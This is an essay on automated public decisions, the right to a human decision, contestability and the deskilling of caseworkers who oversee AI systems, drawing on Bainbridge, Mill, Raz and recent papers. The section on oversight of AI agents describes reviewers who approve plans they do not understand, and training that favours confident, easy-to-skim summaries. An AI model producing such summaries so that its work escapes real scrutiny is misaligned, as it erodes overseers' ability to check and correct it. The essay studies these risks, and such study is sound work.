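In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese suggests that the demand for human decisions may fade. He gives the example of eBay's fully automated tool for resolving disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are more inclined to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. People who wait years for an official's decision might well prefer an automated one, and Coglianese thinks they may one day demand a right to it.

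If people came to prefer automated decisions, the case for keeping machines out of decisions would weaken, but the case for an opt-out would weaken less. People who like the automated decision can leave the opt-out box unticked, and the static view protects the choice of the few who tick it. The stronger objection to an opt-out is cost, because the office would have to keep capable caseworkers for a service that hardly anyone used.

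### Dignity, reasons and the chance to object

Supporters of a human decision can reply that people are owed more than good decisions, including respect for their dignity. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) quotes the scholar Meg Leta Jones, who writes that treating a person "in a wholly computational manner" reduces that person's dignity. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have algorithms evaluate them.

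Huq responds that human decisions may be the less dignified ones. An official in a busy welfare office may rank an applicant hastily, or dislike her, and she has to expose her troubles to a powerful stranger. Some people would find a machine less humiliating. This is a good reason not to assume that human decisions are more dignified, but it doesn't show that machine decisions are. If people differ in what they find degrading, the obvious response is to let them choose, so Huq's argument about dignity is a better argument for keeping an opt-out from machine decisions than for abolishing it.

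Another reply is that the state owes people reasons. Huq observes that it often gives none, for instance when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal. But officials may still owe reasons even if they often don't give them, particularly to a family whose housing depends on the decision. Huq's stronger point is that human minds are opaque too, so a caseworker's stated reason may not be the real one.

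The most practical reply concerns contestability, the ability to challenge a decision and have it overturned. A well-calibrated system can still be wrong about Catherine Taylor. If 1,000 applicants each have an 80% chance of being eligible, and the office pays only those above a threshold of 85%, it will refuse about 800 eligible people. Calibration is a property of the whole group, so it does not help any one applicant show that she is among the 800.

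Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, model a bank that approves a loan if the estimated probability of repayment is above some threshold. The decision can be wrong because the estimate is poor or because the bank's data about the applicant are false. Even with a perfect estimate and true data, the bank may reject someone who would have repaid, because the data do not capture everything about her.

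The usual explanations of AI decisions provide weak grounds for a challenge. Suppose an explanation shows that a loan applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. This odd result suggests that the model makes mistakes about people like her, but it does not show that the decision in her case was mistaken.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three better kinds of evidence. An applicant could show that other equally well-supported models produce a different result in her case. She could show that the bank has recorded something false about her, as happened to Taylor. Or she could point to a fact that the model did not use and that outweighs the rest. They argue that the GDPR already gives people in the EU some legal rights to such evidence.

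All this makes a strong case for a right to contest decisions, but a weaker one for a human reviewer. Once someone has corrected a false record, the system can run again. Facts missing from the model's inputs are harder to deal with, because the reviewer must judge how much an unfamiliar circumstance matters. A human with good judgement can do this, and perhaps so could a second AI system that reads the applicant's letter. The benefits office's caseworkers could not do it in year six, so a right to contest decisions before a human there would do little to help applicants.

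### When nobody is sure what a good decision is

Cox argues that both sides of this debate overlook normative uncertainty, or uncertainty about what one ought to do, which can remain even when all the facts are known. Her title refers to Hercules, the ideal judge whom the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined.

Cox first disputes the argument that only humans can explain their decisions properly. Its supporters want an explanation that matches how the decision-maker actually reached the decision, not just a plausible justification. Cox calls this an "aligned explanation". A judge might think it slightly more likely than not that a landlord is entitled to evict a tenant, but also think that a wrongful eviction would be far worse than wrongly letting the tenant stay. The judge might reasonably rule for the tenant, but would probably argue in the written opinion that the tenant had the better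 legal case, which is not quite the reason for the ruling. Cox concludes that good judges often fail to give aligned explanations, so the demand for them is no reason to prefer a human.

However, Cox thinks the same uncertainty undermines the argument for a better decision. Huq and others assume that designers know what "better" means, or can at least pick an objective in advance and build it into the machine. A machine whose designers picked the more likely view of the law would evict every tenant in this position, however bad a wrongful eviction would be. Cox also objects that picking one view violates dominance, the principle that one should not choose an option that is worse on some views one takes seriously and better on none. If the built-in objective ranks two outcomes equally, nothing makes the machine choose the one that the other views favour.

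How much this matters depends on the decision. Whether an applicant's income is below the limit has a definite answer, so a machine that gets it right more often is better. But people who know all the facts may still disagree about whether a woman who fled a violent partner gave up her previous home "voluntarily". According to Coglianese, Huq accepts that machines may do worse than people at fundamental value choices, so he and Cox disagree less than they first seem to. Designers could also try to build a system that weighs several moral views. Cox claims only that building a machine usually requires fixing its objectives, which can prevent it from responding rationally to uncertainty. She does not show that human officials generally respond well to uncertainty.

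### Competence on the day and over time

An inspector could check compliance with most of these rules on the day of a decision. For Article 22, she would check whether a person took part and whether the applicant can reach a reviewer. Canada's rule similarly requires a human to make the final decision but sets no standard for how well that person must be able to make it. California's opt-out depends on whether the business offers a choice or an appeal.

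The requirement that human involvement be meaningful is stricter. Under European guidance, reviewers should have both the authority and the competence to change a decision. California's rules count human involvement only if the person knows how to interpret the system's output and considers other relevant information. The benefits office would probably meet these standards in year one and fail them in year six. But the standards apply to a reviewer's competence at the time of a decision, so they would not require the office to act in year two or three, while its caseworkers were losing that competence.

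The AI Act comes closest to requiring lasting competence. For as long as organisations use a high-risk system, they must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act is less clear about what these people must be competent to do. A yearly training course might be enough if competence means knowing how the software works, but if it means being able to recognise a wrong recommendation, caseworkers must also know how to judge a claim. The second reading fits Article 14 better, since nobody can sensibly reverse a recommendation without some idea of the right answer.

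The act's separate provision on AI literacy, meaning a basic understanding of AI, does not settle the matter. The compromise text of May 2026 called for measures to support literacy but did not require organisations to guarantee each individual a particular level of it, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Even an employee who understands AI very well could know nothing about housing claims.

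None of these laws requires an office to test how well its staff decide when the system is off. Coglianese, who supports machine decisions, wants public bodies to validate their AI tools before using them and to audit them repeatedly afterwards, so that problems are found early. A benefits office that followed his advice and complied with the AI Act could know its system's error rate for every year since installation, but not the error rate of the caseworkers who are supposed to correct it.

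## The dynamic view: autonomy as a capacity that changes with use

### Bainbridge's irony of automation

Long before the AI Act, Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that supervising automated industrial plants and aircraft cockpits can leave people unable to correct them. Designers who automate a plant because they think human operators are unreliable still leave the operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Both tasks require skills that the operators now have little chance to practise.

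Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert operator who has only been watching an automatic system may have become a novice again. An experienced operator can change the level of a process smoothly with few adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. When the out-of-practice expert takes over, she can't easily tell whether such swings come from a fault in the plant or from her own clumsy control. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the plant needs an unusually skilled operator.

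Knowledge fades similarly. People recall what they use often. They come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. A benefits office that hired new caseworkers in year four would have the same problem, because they would never have judged files unaided.

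Watching the machine is no easier. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The plant's owners also ask the operator to check the decisions of a computer they installed because it makes better decisions than the operator. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". It would be impossible on the operator's first day too, so loss of skill does not explain every failure of oversight.

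### From skill to autonomy

Bainbridge wanted plants to run safely and did not discuss autonomy. Her argument bears on autonomy only if governing oneself involves abilities that can grow or fade. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, an essay from May 2026, Cavalli defends a broad version of that idea. He quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who said that autonomy "is an ongoing process" and dismissed the idea of a person free from all outside influence as fantasy. Cavalli places autonomy on a scale from 0 (complete determination by other things) to 1 (self-determination). A person moves up and down the scale as her circumstances change, so Cavalli would protect autonomy mainly by looking after the environments in which people think and choose.

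Cavalli wants to keep the older, legal idea of autonomy. He calls norms such as informed consent "achievements to be defended" and rejects any paternalistic redesign of people's behaviour. But he gives no way to measure where someone stands on the scale, so an inspector could not use the scale as a test. His account does explain why a verdict on autonomy can go out of date. If autonomy changes over time, an inspector who visited the benefits office in year one learned little about autonomy there in year six.

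### How reliance could feed on itself

Suppose in year one a caseworker works out each award himself and then looks at the system's recommendation. The two nearly always agree, and he has many files to get through, so he starts reading the recommendation first. Soon he works out the award only when a case looks odd. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, observes that each act of delegation may be reasonable, even efficient, but that together they erode the skill.

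With less practice, he becomes slower, less accurate and worse at spotting the system's mistakes. When he worked out every award himself, he could spot a wrong recommendation because it differed from his own answer, but now he has no answer to compare it with. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a future in which a person can delegate a task but cannot accurately judge the outcome.

His weaker skill then makes it more reasonable to rely on the system. If the system gets 90 files in 100 right and he gets 88, he has good reason to trust his own view when he feels sure of it. If his accuracy falls to 70 in 100, he does better by following the system almost every time, which leaves him with even less practice. He is responding sensibly to his own ability, so his growing reliance doesn't require laziness or automation bias.

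*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) calls this cycle the "Delegation Feedback Loop". As people's capacity falls, delegating more tasks becomes rational, which reduces their capacity further. In a mathematical model by Huang and Vishnoi, based on a similar assumption, early gains in performance can hide later losses.

According to *The Cognitive Divergence*, there is evidence for the individual steps, but no long-term study has tested the complete loop. That is a serious gap, because any step, however plausible, could fail to lead to the next. The odd cases might give the caseworker enough practice to stay competent, or his skill might decline a little and then level off.

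### Errors that give no warning

The caseworker might escape the loop if the system's mistakes were obvious, because each one would remind him to check. Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI systems usually lack such warning signs. Someone who picks up a broken shovel can see and feel the damage. Radiologists learn to recognise how an MRI scanner goes wrong, so they pause the scan if the patient stops holding their breath. But an image classifier that has learned to associate bananas with bright yellow may label another yellow object a banana without any sign of error. Its confidence score may not help, because small changes to an image can make a system wildly wrong but still highly confident.

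Buijsman and colleagues conclude that this harms metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. Doubt normally prompts people to slow down and look again. Without it, they carry on even when their decisions work against their own aims. This can happen the first time someone uses a system. The static view can partly deal with this problem because its knowledge condition requires the person to know how the AI would act.

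The loss over time comes from deskilling, which Buijsman and colleagues divide into two kinds. In cognitive deskilling, people lose the knowledge and skill to judge a case. In metacognitive deskilling, they lose confidence in judgements they make without the AI. A caseworker might therefore still recognise a wrong refusal but no longer trust himself enough to overrule it.

They don't think every such loss is a problem. A programmer who writes worse code alone but better code with an AI assistant may have made a good trade. They worry much more about people losing the ability to make decisions or losing control over their own values.

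### Values that change unnoticed

Buijsman and colleagues argue that even when a decision fits the values a person holds at the time, those values may have come from an inauthentic process. As a minimum condition, they propose that a person must in principle be able to become aware that her values have changed. Otherwise she cannot judge whether the change fits her deeper commitments.

An experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues suggests that people often don't notice when an AI writing assistant influences their opinions. Participants wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from an assistant biased toward one side. Their posts tended to reflect the assistant's bias, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing view, and 30% when it contradicted that view.

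The experiment doesn't show that years of using AI change people's deeper values. Buijsman and colleagues call that claim a postulate based on emerging evidence. Their condition may also be too broad. A new caseworker who sits beside a strict colleague may become suspicious of applicants with missing payslips and never notice the change. If that is an ordinary part of learning a job, defenders of the condition need to explain why the same change is worse when it comes from software.

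One possible explanation is that the strict colleague influences one person, who may later work with someone more lenient, whereas the system influences the whole office in the same direction. After several years, all the caseworkers might treat missing payslips as suspicious and regard this as their own professional judgement. Each decision would fit the values of the person who made it, and nobody in the office would still disagree.

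Buijsman and colleagues think that changed values are harder to detect and repair than lost competence. They suggest that removing the AI system may sometimes be enough to restore competence. That seems more likely for a caseworker who has stopped paying attention than for one who has forgotten how to assess a claim. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* points out that giving a task back to a person does not immediately restore the skill to do it.

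### A resource that runs down and recovers

*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* offers a theory that separates lapses of attention from lost skill. It treats autonomy as a resource that people can deplete and restore, with two components. "State bandwidth" is the attention a person has available for active judgement, which rises and falls over minutes or hours. "Structural capacity" is the person's underlying competence, which practice builds and disuse erodes over weeks to years.

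A caseworker who has spent the afternoon approving an automated system's recommendations may recover his state bandwidth if he turns the system off and thinks for himself. If he has lost structural capacity, the same break gives him only "the experience of agency without its substance", so he will feel in charge but still decide badly. This distinction also separates the theory from older accounts of willpower as a fuel that runs out, whose findings researchers have not reliably replicated.

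The theory's most distinctive claim is that people can delegate a good deal and keep most of their ability, but beyond a "surrender threshold" their ability drops sharply. They also become reluctant to work without the AI and uncomfortable with the uncertainty of deciding alone. The loss need not be permanent, since people generally relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. But relearning takes time, which a pilot does not have in an emergency. A benefits office could retrain its staff, but applicants would have to wait or accept worse decisions in the meantime.

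In advanced cases, the theory predicts "preference inversion", in which people come to experience their dependence as something they want. The term applies only if someone prefers to go on delegating, can no longer do the task adequately alone, and denies or discounts the loss, so it excludes a person who delegates knowing what she has given up. The static view has difficulty with preference inversion because it relies on people to use their power to take a decision back, and these people see no reason to.

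An old objection to all such theories is that people kept their abilities, or exchanged them for better ones, despite similar warnings about earlier technologies. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and critics later made similar complaints about printing and calculators. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* replies that AI can replace judgement, whereas a calculator replaces only arithmetic. It adds that companies often design AI products to maximise their use, and that many of these products adapt to each user. These last two differences might not apply to the benefits office, whose software need not compete for attention or remember anything about the caseworkers. The point about judgement does apply, because judging claims is most of what a caseworker does.

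The theory is testable, though nobody has yet located the threshold. The threshold claim would be false if unaided performance declined in a straight line as people delegated more. Researchers would have to follow individuals, because a group's average can decline smoothly even if each person declines suddenly at a different time.

### How oversight could wear down the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Users often have to oversee the agent too, approving its actions as it works, but it produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than they can review them. After many requests for approval, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that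 an agent will do what its plan describes.

Mitchell and colleagues summarise their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". The overseer needs critical judgement and knowledge of the task, but approving an agent's work gives her few chances to use either. The law may therefore require a person to supervise a system even though supervising it makes her less able to do so.

They also describe how the machine could change along with the person. Developers commonly train AI models on human feedback and evaluate agents partly by whether users approve of what they do. A tired overseer may approve a plan she does not understand because the explanation reads well, when an alert one would refuse. If developers treat every approval as a sign of success, training will favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Without anyone intending it, the next version of the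 agent becomes harder to scrutinise, people approve its work with even less thought, and their approvals become still less informative.

The benefits office example assumed that the system was as accurate in year six as in year one. But if its supplier retrained it on the caseworkers' approvals, the system might get worse just as the caseworkers became unable to notice. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility but do not show it happening in a deployed system.

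They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions she must authorise, and that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The point about speed is weaker for a benefits system that stays the same for years, but its users might adapt simply by learning to approve its actions quickly.

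Another objection is that better explanations of what an agent is doing would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help but note that users rarely study the details and that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust. They also think long use of AI weakens the critical attention needed to understand an explanation.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at aligning AI with human preferences. The usual training methods depend on human ratings, they argue, so people whose judgement has declined would be teaching the systems meant to make that judgement unnecessary. They add that developers increasingly use feedback from AI instead, which makes human feedback less able to correct mistakes. But this shift would also weaken the feedback loop they describe, because careless human approvals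 would influence training less.

### Fewer options without any loss of skill

A person can lose options even if she keeps all her skills. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) gave an early version of this argument in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. Many AI safety researchers want systems to do what people intend. Mitelut and colleagues object that people's intentions change in response to the AI, so a system could satisfy present intentions and still leave people with fewer choices later. They define agency as having several worthwhile goals available in the future and being able to achieve them. Their proposed measure can penalise the loss of any single goal, so a big gain in one does not automatically make up for losing the others.

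They illustrate the problem by simulating a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions. In the simplest simulation, the actions pay 1, 4, 10 or 100 points, with success rates of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%. Each is therefore worth one point on average, and the simulated person picks at random. An AI watches 10,000 choices and estimates which action is best. Because of chance runs of success and failure, it picks the 10-point action as best 31% of the time and the 100-point action only 18% of the time, even though the person has no preference among the actions.

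In the next simulation, the value the person places on each action drifts at random, to represent the influence of the outside world. Over 10,000 steps, she keeps choosing all four actions about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends the action it expects her to value most and raises the value she places on it. Although this nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random influence, she ends up choosing a single action nearly all the time.

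Small nudges have this effect because they keep pushing in the same direction, whereas random influences partly cancel out. Making an action more attractive gives the AI more reason to recommend it again. Mitelut and colleagues also tested an AI that used the person's original values and never updated them. This slowed the narrowing but did not prevent it. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift the value of an option did preserve the person's choices, a result they call trivial.

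The simulations show that a helpful, truthful system could narrow someone's choices without any hidden aim. They do not show how often this happens, because the researchers assumed that each recommendation makes the recommended action more attractive, whereas real people get bored and some do the opposite of what they are told. The simulated person received more reward with the AI than without it. She could still choose the other three actions but no longer wanted to, so a defender of the static view could say that she had merely developed a strong preference.

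Mitelut and colleagues would reply that the preference came from the AI's own influence. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) describes a similar "autonomy trap", in which people who consent to a company training AI on their data may help create systems that later restrict their options.

### Repeating the static test

The best reply to the dynamic view is that the static test can be repeated. A defender of the static view can accept that abilities change and ask an inspector to return to the benefits office every year. She can also require effective revocability rather than just a working switch, so the inspector would test the caseworkers on a sample of files with the system off. The office would pass in year one and fail once the caseworkers had lost too much of their skill, and would then have to retrain them.

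*AI as Teammate* supports this reply. It describes deskilling as the most visible of the harms to learning it discusses, because people start to do badly in assessments they used to pass. The remedy is also simple in principle, since the learner can start practising again. Another advantage of repeated testing is that it doesn't rely on the delegation feedback loop, which researchers have not yet tested as a whole. If the caseworkers stay competent, the office can carry on as before.

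The inspector should measure unaided performance directly, because the gap between aided and unaided performance can mislead her. In an example from *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems*, people's performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while their unaided performance falls from 80 to 70. The advantage of using AI grows from 10 points to 15, so the arrangement looks more successful although both results are worse. The inspector also needs correct answers that do not come from the system. Otherwise, she will mark a caseworker who has learned to imitate the system's mistakes as correct.

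Even a well-designed test of competence would miss some of the changes that Buijsman and colleagues describe. A caseworker may judge files well when the system is off but still lack the confidence to overrule it when it is on. The inspector could check for this by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones. Changes in values are harder to test for, because she would have to know what the caseworkers would have cared about if they had never used the system.

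### What remains in dispute

A repeated test detects a loss only after it has happened. This matters little if skills fade over years and return within weeks, because an annual inspection would catch the decline while it was still small and easy to reverse. But if there is a surrender threshold, the caseworkers could do well in several inspections and then decline sharply before the next one, with little warning from their earlier results.

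Staff turnover makes the problem worse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that the tasks junior staff learn from are those organisations are most likely to hand to AI. A recruit who never learned to judge a file has no skill to lose, so an inspector who tracked individuals could find no decline in anyone while the office became incompetent. By the time she noticed, the people who could have taught the recruits might have retired.

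Using AI may also cause a loss that no test of the same people can reveal. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* points out that testing someone without AI shows what she can do now, but not what she could have done if she had never used it. A caseworker who gets 80% of files right in both year one and year six has not got worse, but he might have reached 90% with six years of practice without AI. On the static view he has lost nothing, but someone who sees autonomy as a capacity that people develop could say the office has held him back.

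A series of acceptable steps can also lead to an unacceptable result. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) gives an example. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes it, a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always has a reason to move up. If he keeps doing so, he ends up in excruciating pain that he would not have accepted for any amount of money.

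The man in the puzzle may try out all the settings every week, so he has plenty of information. His mistake is to compare each setting only with the next one. An office would make the same mistake if each year it checked only whether its caseworkers were noticeably worse than the year before. It could avoid this by setting a minimum standard in the first year and refusing to lower it. The office is better placed than the man because it can usually retrain people. The comparison is closest when the office can still reverse course formally but no longer in practice.

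Delegation can also weaken the bodies that are supposed to set and enforce such a standard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that individually reasonable decisions to delegate could together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise arrangements. It adds that dependence or temporary delegation becomes a permanent loss of control only if people have no realistic way to restore that control. An inspectorate that let an AI system mark the caseworkers' tests might be taking a small step in that direction, because its own staff would get less practice at recognising a good decision.

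With frequent tests and a fixed minimum standard, the two views would agree about most offices most of the time, but they would still disagree about an office that passes today and will probably fail later. Suppose the manager has good evidence in year one that her caseworkers will fall below the standard by year four. On the static view, she has done nothing wrong yet, since everyone can still choose and the caseworkers can still judge a file. On the dynamic view, she is already failing to respect their autonomy, because she expects the way she runs the office to destroy their ability to decide.

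A defender of the static view can object that forecasts are often wrong, and that it is paternalistic to restrict people's choices now to protect abilities they may not want to keep. But the manager's decisions, like those of her caseworkers, affect applicants, who had no say in how she runs the office. If she waits for a failed inspection before acting, some applicants will already have asked for a human decision and got one from a caseworker who could no longer judge their case.

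## When losing an ability is a loss of autonomy, and whether consent excuses it

The manager of the benefits office could defend herself in two ways. She could say that her caseworkers will lose a skill, as people often do when their tools improve, but will remain as autonomous as anyone else. Or she could say that they agreed to work with the system, so they chose the loss. Each would be a good defence for some people who rely on AI, and philosophers debated both long before AI existed.

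### Skills worth giving up

The first defence works well for the coder who now writes worse code alone but better code with an AI assistant. Buijsman and colleagues think she may have made a good trade. She has given up some autonomy in one task but gained more in pursuing her larger goals. Suppose she always wanted to publish a game but never got further than the opening screen. With the assistant she can finish it, so it would be odd to say she was freer before.

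A dynamic view that treated every lost skill as lost autonomy would be too broad, because anyone who specialises lets other abilities go. A lawyer who gave up the piano at eighteen plays badly now, but she governs her life as well as she did before.

Buijsman and colleagues distinguish losing a skill like coding from losing the ability to make decisions, but this distinction is hard to apply because coding involves many decisions, such as how long a program should keep customers' data. Their discussion of deskilling suggests a better one. They see particular problems where people have to keep monitoring the quality of an AI system's decisions, and where people use AI in some settings but must decide without it in others. The coder may never be in either position, but the caseworker is in both, since his job is to check the system's recommendations and applicants who tick the box want him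 to decide without it.

### Judging the delegate

A person can judge whether someone else should do a job without being able to do it herself. A patient who can't perform a hip operation can still ask how often her surgeon has done one and get a second opinion. She needs some evidence about the surgeon's work from a source other than the surgeon. The coder has such evidence about her assistant, because she can run the game and see whether it works. Losing a skill takes away a person's ability to judge a delegation only when she relied on that skill for the evidence.

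By this test, the benefits office has lost part of its power to choose whether a person or the system decides. The manager could still decide sensibly whether to keep the system, even if she has never judged a claim, by comparing its past recommendations with an appeals tribunal's rulings. The caseworker cannot check the recommendation on a new claim this way, because no tribunal has ruled on it yet. He used to compare the recommendation with his own view of the claim, but he no longer has one. The applicant who ticks the box is asking about her own claim, so the manager's knowledge of the overall error rate is little help to her.

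Coding can fail the same test. A program that runs smoothly may still expose its users' passwords, and someone who can no longer read the code will not find out by running it. Losing this ability is harmless if the coder makes games for fun, but serious if she looks after a hospital's records.

Delegating any decision well takes certain abilities. Someone who can no longer follow a long argument, or imagine that a confident answer might be wrong, will choose surgeons, lawyers and software badly. The Mill scholar Ten (1980) considers an argument for protecting such abilities even when the person who has them objects. The argument is that people need a minimum of intellectual and physical powers to develop in any direction, so stopping someone from destroying hers may help her development more than it hinders it. In Ten's account, John Stuart Mill replies that she may value what she is doing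 enough to take the risk, and that nobody else can judge this for her.

### Having enough options

Joseph Raz's three conditions for autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) offer a way to decide how much loss is too much. Davradou and Wood (2000) summarise them in *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* as appropriate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence. Because the range only has to be adequate, someone can lose an option and remain autonomous if enough good ones are left.

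Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* discusses a version in which the man fell through bad luck, without being pushed or tricked. He still cannot lead his life on his own terms, because his only remaining choices are trivial. If luck alone can deprive someone of autonomy, the manager cannot clear herself just by pointing out that nobody forced her caseworkers to depend on the system.

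But the caseworkers have far more options than Raz's man in the pit. In year six each of them can follow the system, guess or resign, and each has as many options outside the office as before. Raz and Wall consider a person's life as a whole, and by that standard each caseworker probably has enough options. The answer might be different for someone who had built her life around the ability she lost, such as a doctor who took up medicine because she loved diagnosing patients.

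Wall argues that we should apply a more demanding standard and ask what range of options is best for a person, not only whether she has enough. Losing a valuable option could then set back her autonomy even if she had plenty left. However, he denies that more options are always better. People lead their lives on their own terms partly by making commitments that rule out other options. A marriage between equals restricts what both can do later, but it leaves them enough choices to keep directing their lives. A defender of the dynamic view should allow for this too, because letting one ability fade to develop another can be a way of taking charge of one's life.

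Wall also imagines someone who thinks she has several options, weighs them carefully and picks the one she likes best, which was the only one she had. When she learns this, she feels that her choice lacked something significant, although she got what she wanted. An applicant in year six could be in the same position. She ticks the box, and the caseworker copies out the system's recommendation. She receives her award and has no complaint about the money, but the choice on the form was not real.

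### Being content with the loss

By year six, some caseworkers may say they never much liked judging files. Philosophers call a preference "adaptive" when someone forms it in response to having few options, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, describe an employer who values an employee's skill so highly that he keeps promoting equally qualified colleagues and leaves her where she is. She comes to think management would not suit her anyway, since it would mean longer hours and a lot to learn. Her preference is sincere, but Rubel and colleagues hold that it conflicts with her autonomy because she formed it in response to limited opportunities.

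The idea is easy to overuse. People adapt to limits all the time, often wisely, and a retired footballer who has come to prefer gardening does not need help. One way to check is to offer the lost option again. If the office offered its caseworkers six months of paid retraining and most of them eagerly accepted, their earlier contentment would look like sour grapes. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because they might dislike the work or be afraid of finding out how bad at it they had become.

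Theories of autonomy differ on whether the origin of a preference matters. Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, illustrates the point with an alcoholic who longs to turn down a refill but, to his despair, accepts one when his host offers it. He acts on his choice but can't make the choice he wishes to make. On Frankfurt's view, a person's will is free when the desire that moves her is one she wants to be moved by, regardless of how she came to have that desire.

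An account of this type supports the static view, since the only desires an assessor needs to know about are the person's present ones. A caseworker who wants to follow the system, and is glad that he wants to, counts as autonomous. Rubel and colleagues object to accounts based only on such higher-order preferences, because a person may have formed these, too, under oppressive or very limited conditions.

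John Christman's account of autonomy considers a person's past. According to Rubel and colleagues, he requires authenticity and competence, which includes being able to reflect critically on one's values and act on them. He considers a person's values authentic if she would not feel alienated from them after reflecting on them at length, under varied conditions, and considering how she came to hold them. She is alienated if she cannot fit them into an acceptable story of who she has been over time. One caseworker might remember that he took the job to help people keep their homes, and be dismayed that he now likes it because it requires nothing of him. Another might be glad to be rid of decisions that used to keep him awake.

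Christman's account supports the dynamic view in one respect, because it shows that looking only at what people want at one moment can mislead. But the second caseworker would pass Christman's test of authenticity despite having lost the same skill as the first. The test also concerns how values formed, whereas the dynamic view's most disputed verdict concerns what will happen to the caseworkers after year one. To support that verdict, a defender would have to argue that Christman's other condition, competence, includes the ability to judge files. This would stretch what Christman means by competence, since a caseworker who cannot judge a file can still reflect on his life.

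### Free not to be free

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) contains the best-known argument against letting people give up their freedom. Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, never for the adult's own good. Yet he agreed that the law should not recognise a contract in which someone sells himself as a slave.

Mill argues that we normally leave people alone out of regard for their liberty, and because someone's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least bearable. A man who sells himself into slavery gives up all future use of his liberty in a single act. Afterwards, his remaining a slave is no evidence that slavery suits him, because he cannot leave. The sale therefore defeats the purpose of letting him dispose of his own life, and Mill concludes that being "allowed to alienate his freedom" is not freedom.

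The point about evidence applies to AI better than the point about slavery. When the caseworker followed the system in year one, he could have judged the file himself, so his choice was evidence of how useful he found it. In year six he follows it because he has no alternative. A survey showing that all the caseworkers use the system and hardly any override it would therefore be reassuring in year one but almost worthless in year six.

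Mill thought his reasons applied well beyond slavery. He wrote that people should perhaps have some liberty to withdraw from any contract except those about money. He also cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements to provide personal services should bind people only for a limited time. These arguments support the static view's requirement that people be able to reverse a delegation.

Mill also believed that judgement improves with use, which is the central idea of the dynamic view. In what Feinberg calls Mill's "moral muscles" argument, perception, judgement and moral preference grow stronger only through exercise. Exercise requires constant choosing, so people must be free to make even foolish choices about their own lives. For Mill, then, the need for practice was a reason to leave people alone. It becomes a reason to interfere only if people use their freedom to stop choosing,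 and Mill's slave is one of the few people he describes who do.

Elsewhere in the same chapter, Mill recommends jury service and local self-government partly as training, even where officials would do the job better. He adds, however, that these are "not questions of liberty" but "questions of development". A defender of the static view could likewise say that the caseworkers' development has suffered while their liberty is intact. Mill's next point is less helpful to her, because he says that people without the habits and powers gained from such practice can neither make a free constitution work nor preserve it.

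### What the critics found wrong with Mill's argument

In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin rejects part of Mill's argument for refusing to recognise a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. A slave's later conduct may be no evidence of what is good for him, but the law is limiting a choice he makes while he is still free, and he may be right that the contract serves his interests best. Dworkin thinks the real reason for refusing to recognise the contract is to preserve the man's liberty to make future choices. He draws from this the narrow principle that paternalism is justified only to preserve a wider range of freedom for the person concerned.

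Ten points out that Mill lets people give up much of their freedom in other ways. Mill disliked Mormon polygamy and compared it to riveting chains on half the community, but he opposed intervening because the women had agreed to marry. Ten infers that slavery is different because the loss of freedom is complete and permanent. This may not be the whole explanation, since Mill's letters also condemn voluntary "coolie" labour contracts, which usually ran for a fixed number of years.

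Ten suggests a different defence. Suppose that after a few years the slave hates his condition and refuses to obey, and his owner asks a court to enforce the contract. By enforcing it, the court would help one man harm another who no longer consents. Mill always allowed preventing harm to others, so the court can refuse without appealing to paternalism. On this argument, a "slavery" contract should be enforceable if it comes up for renewal often and limits what the owner can demand.

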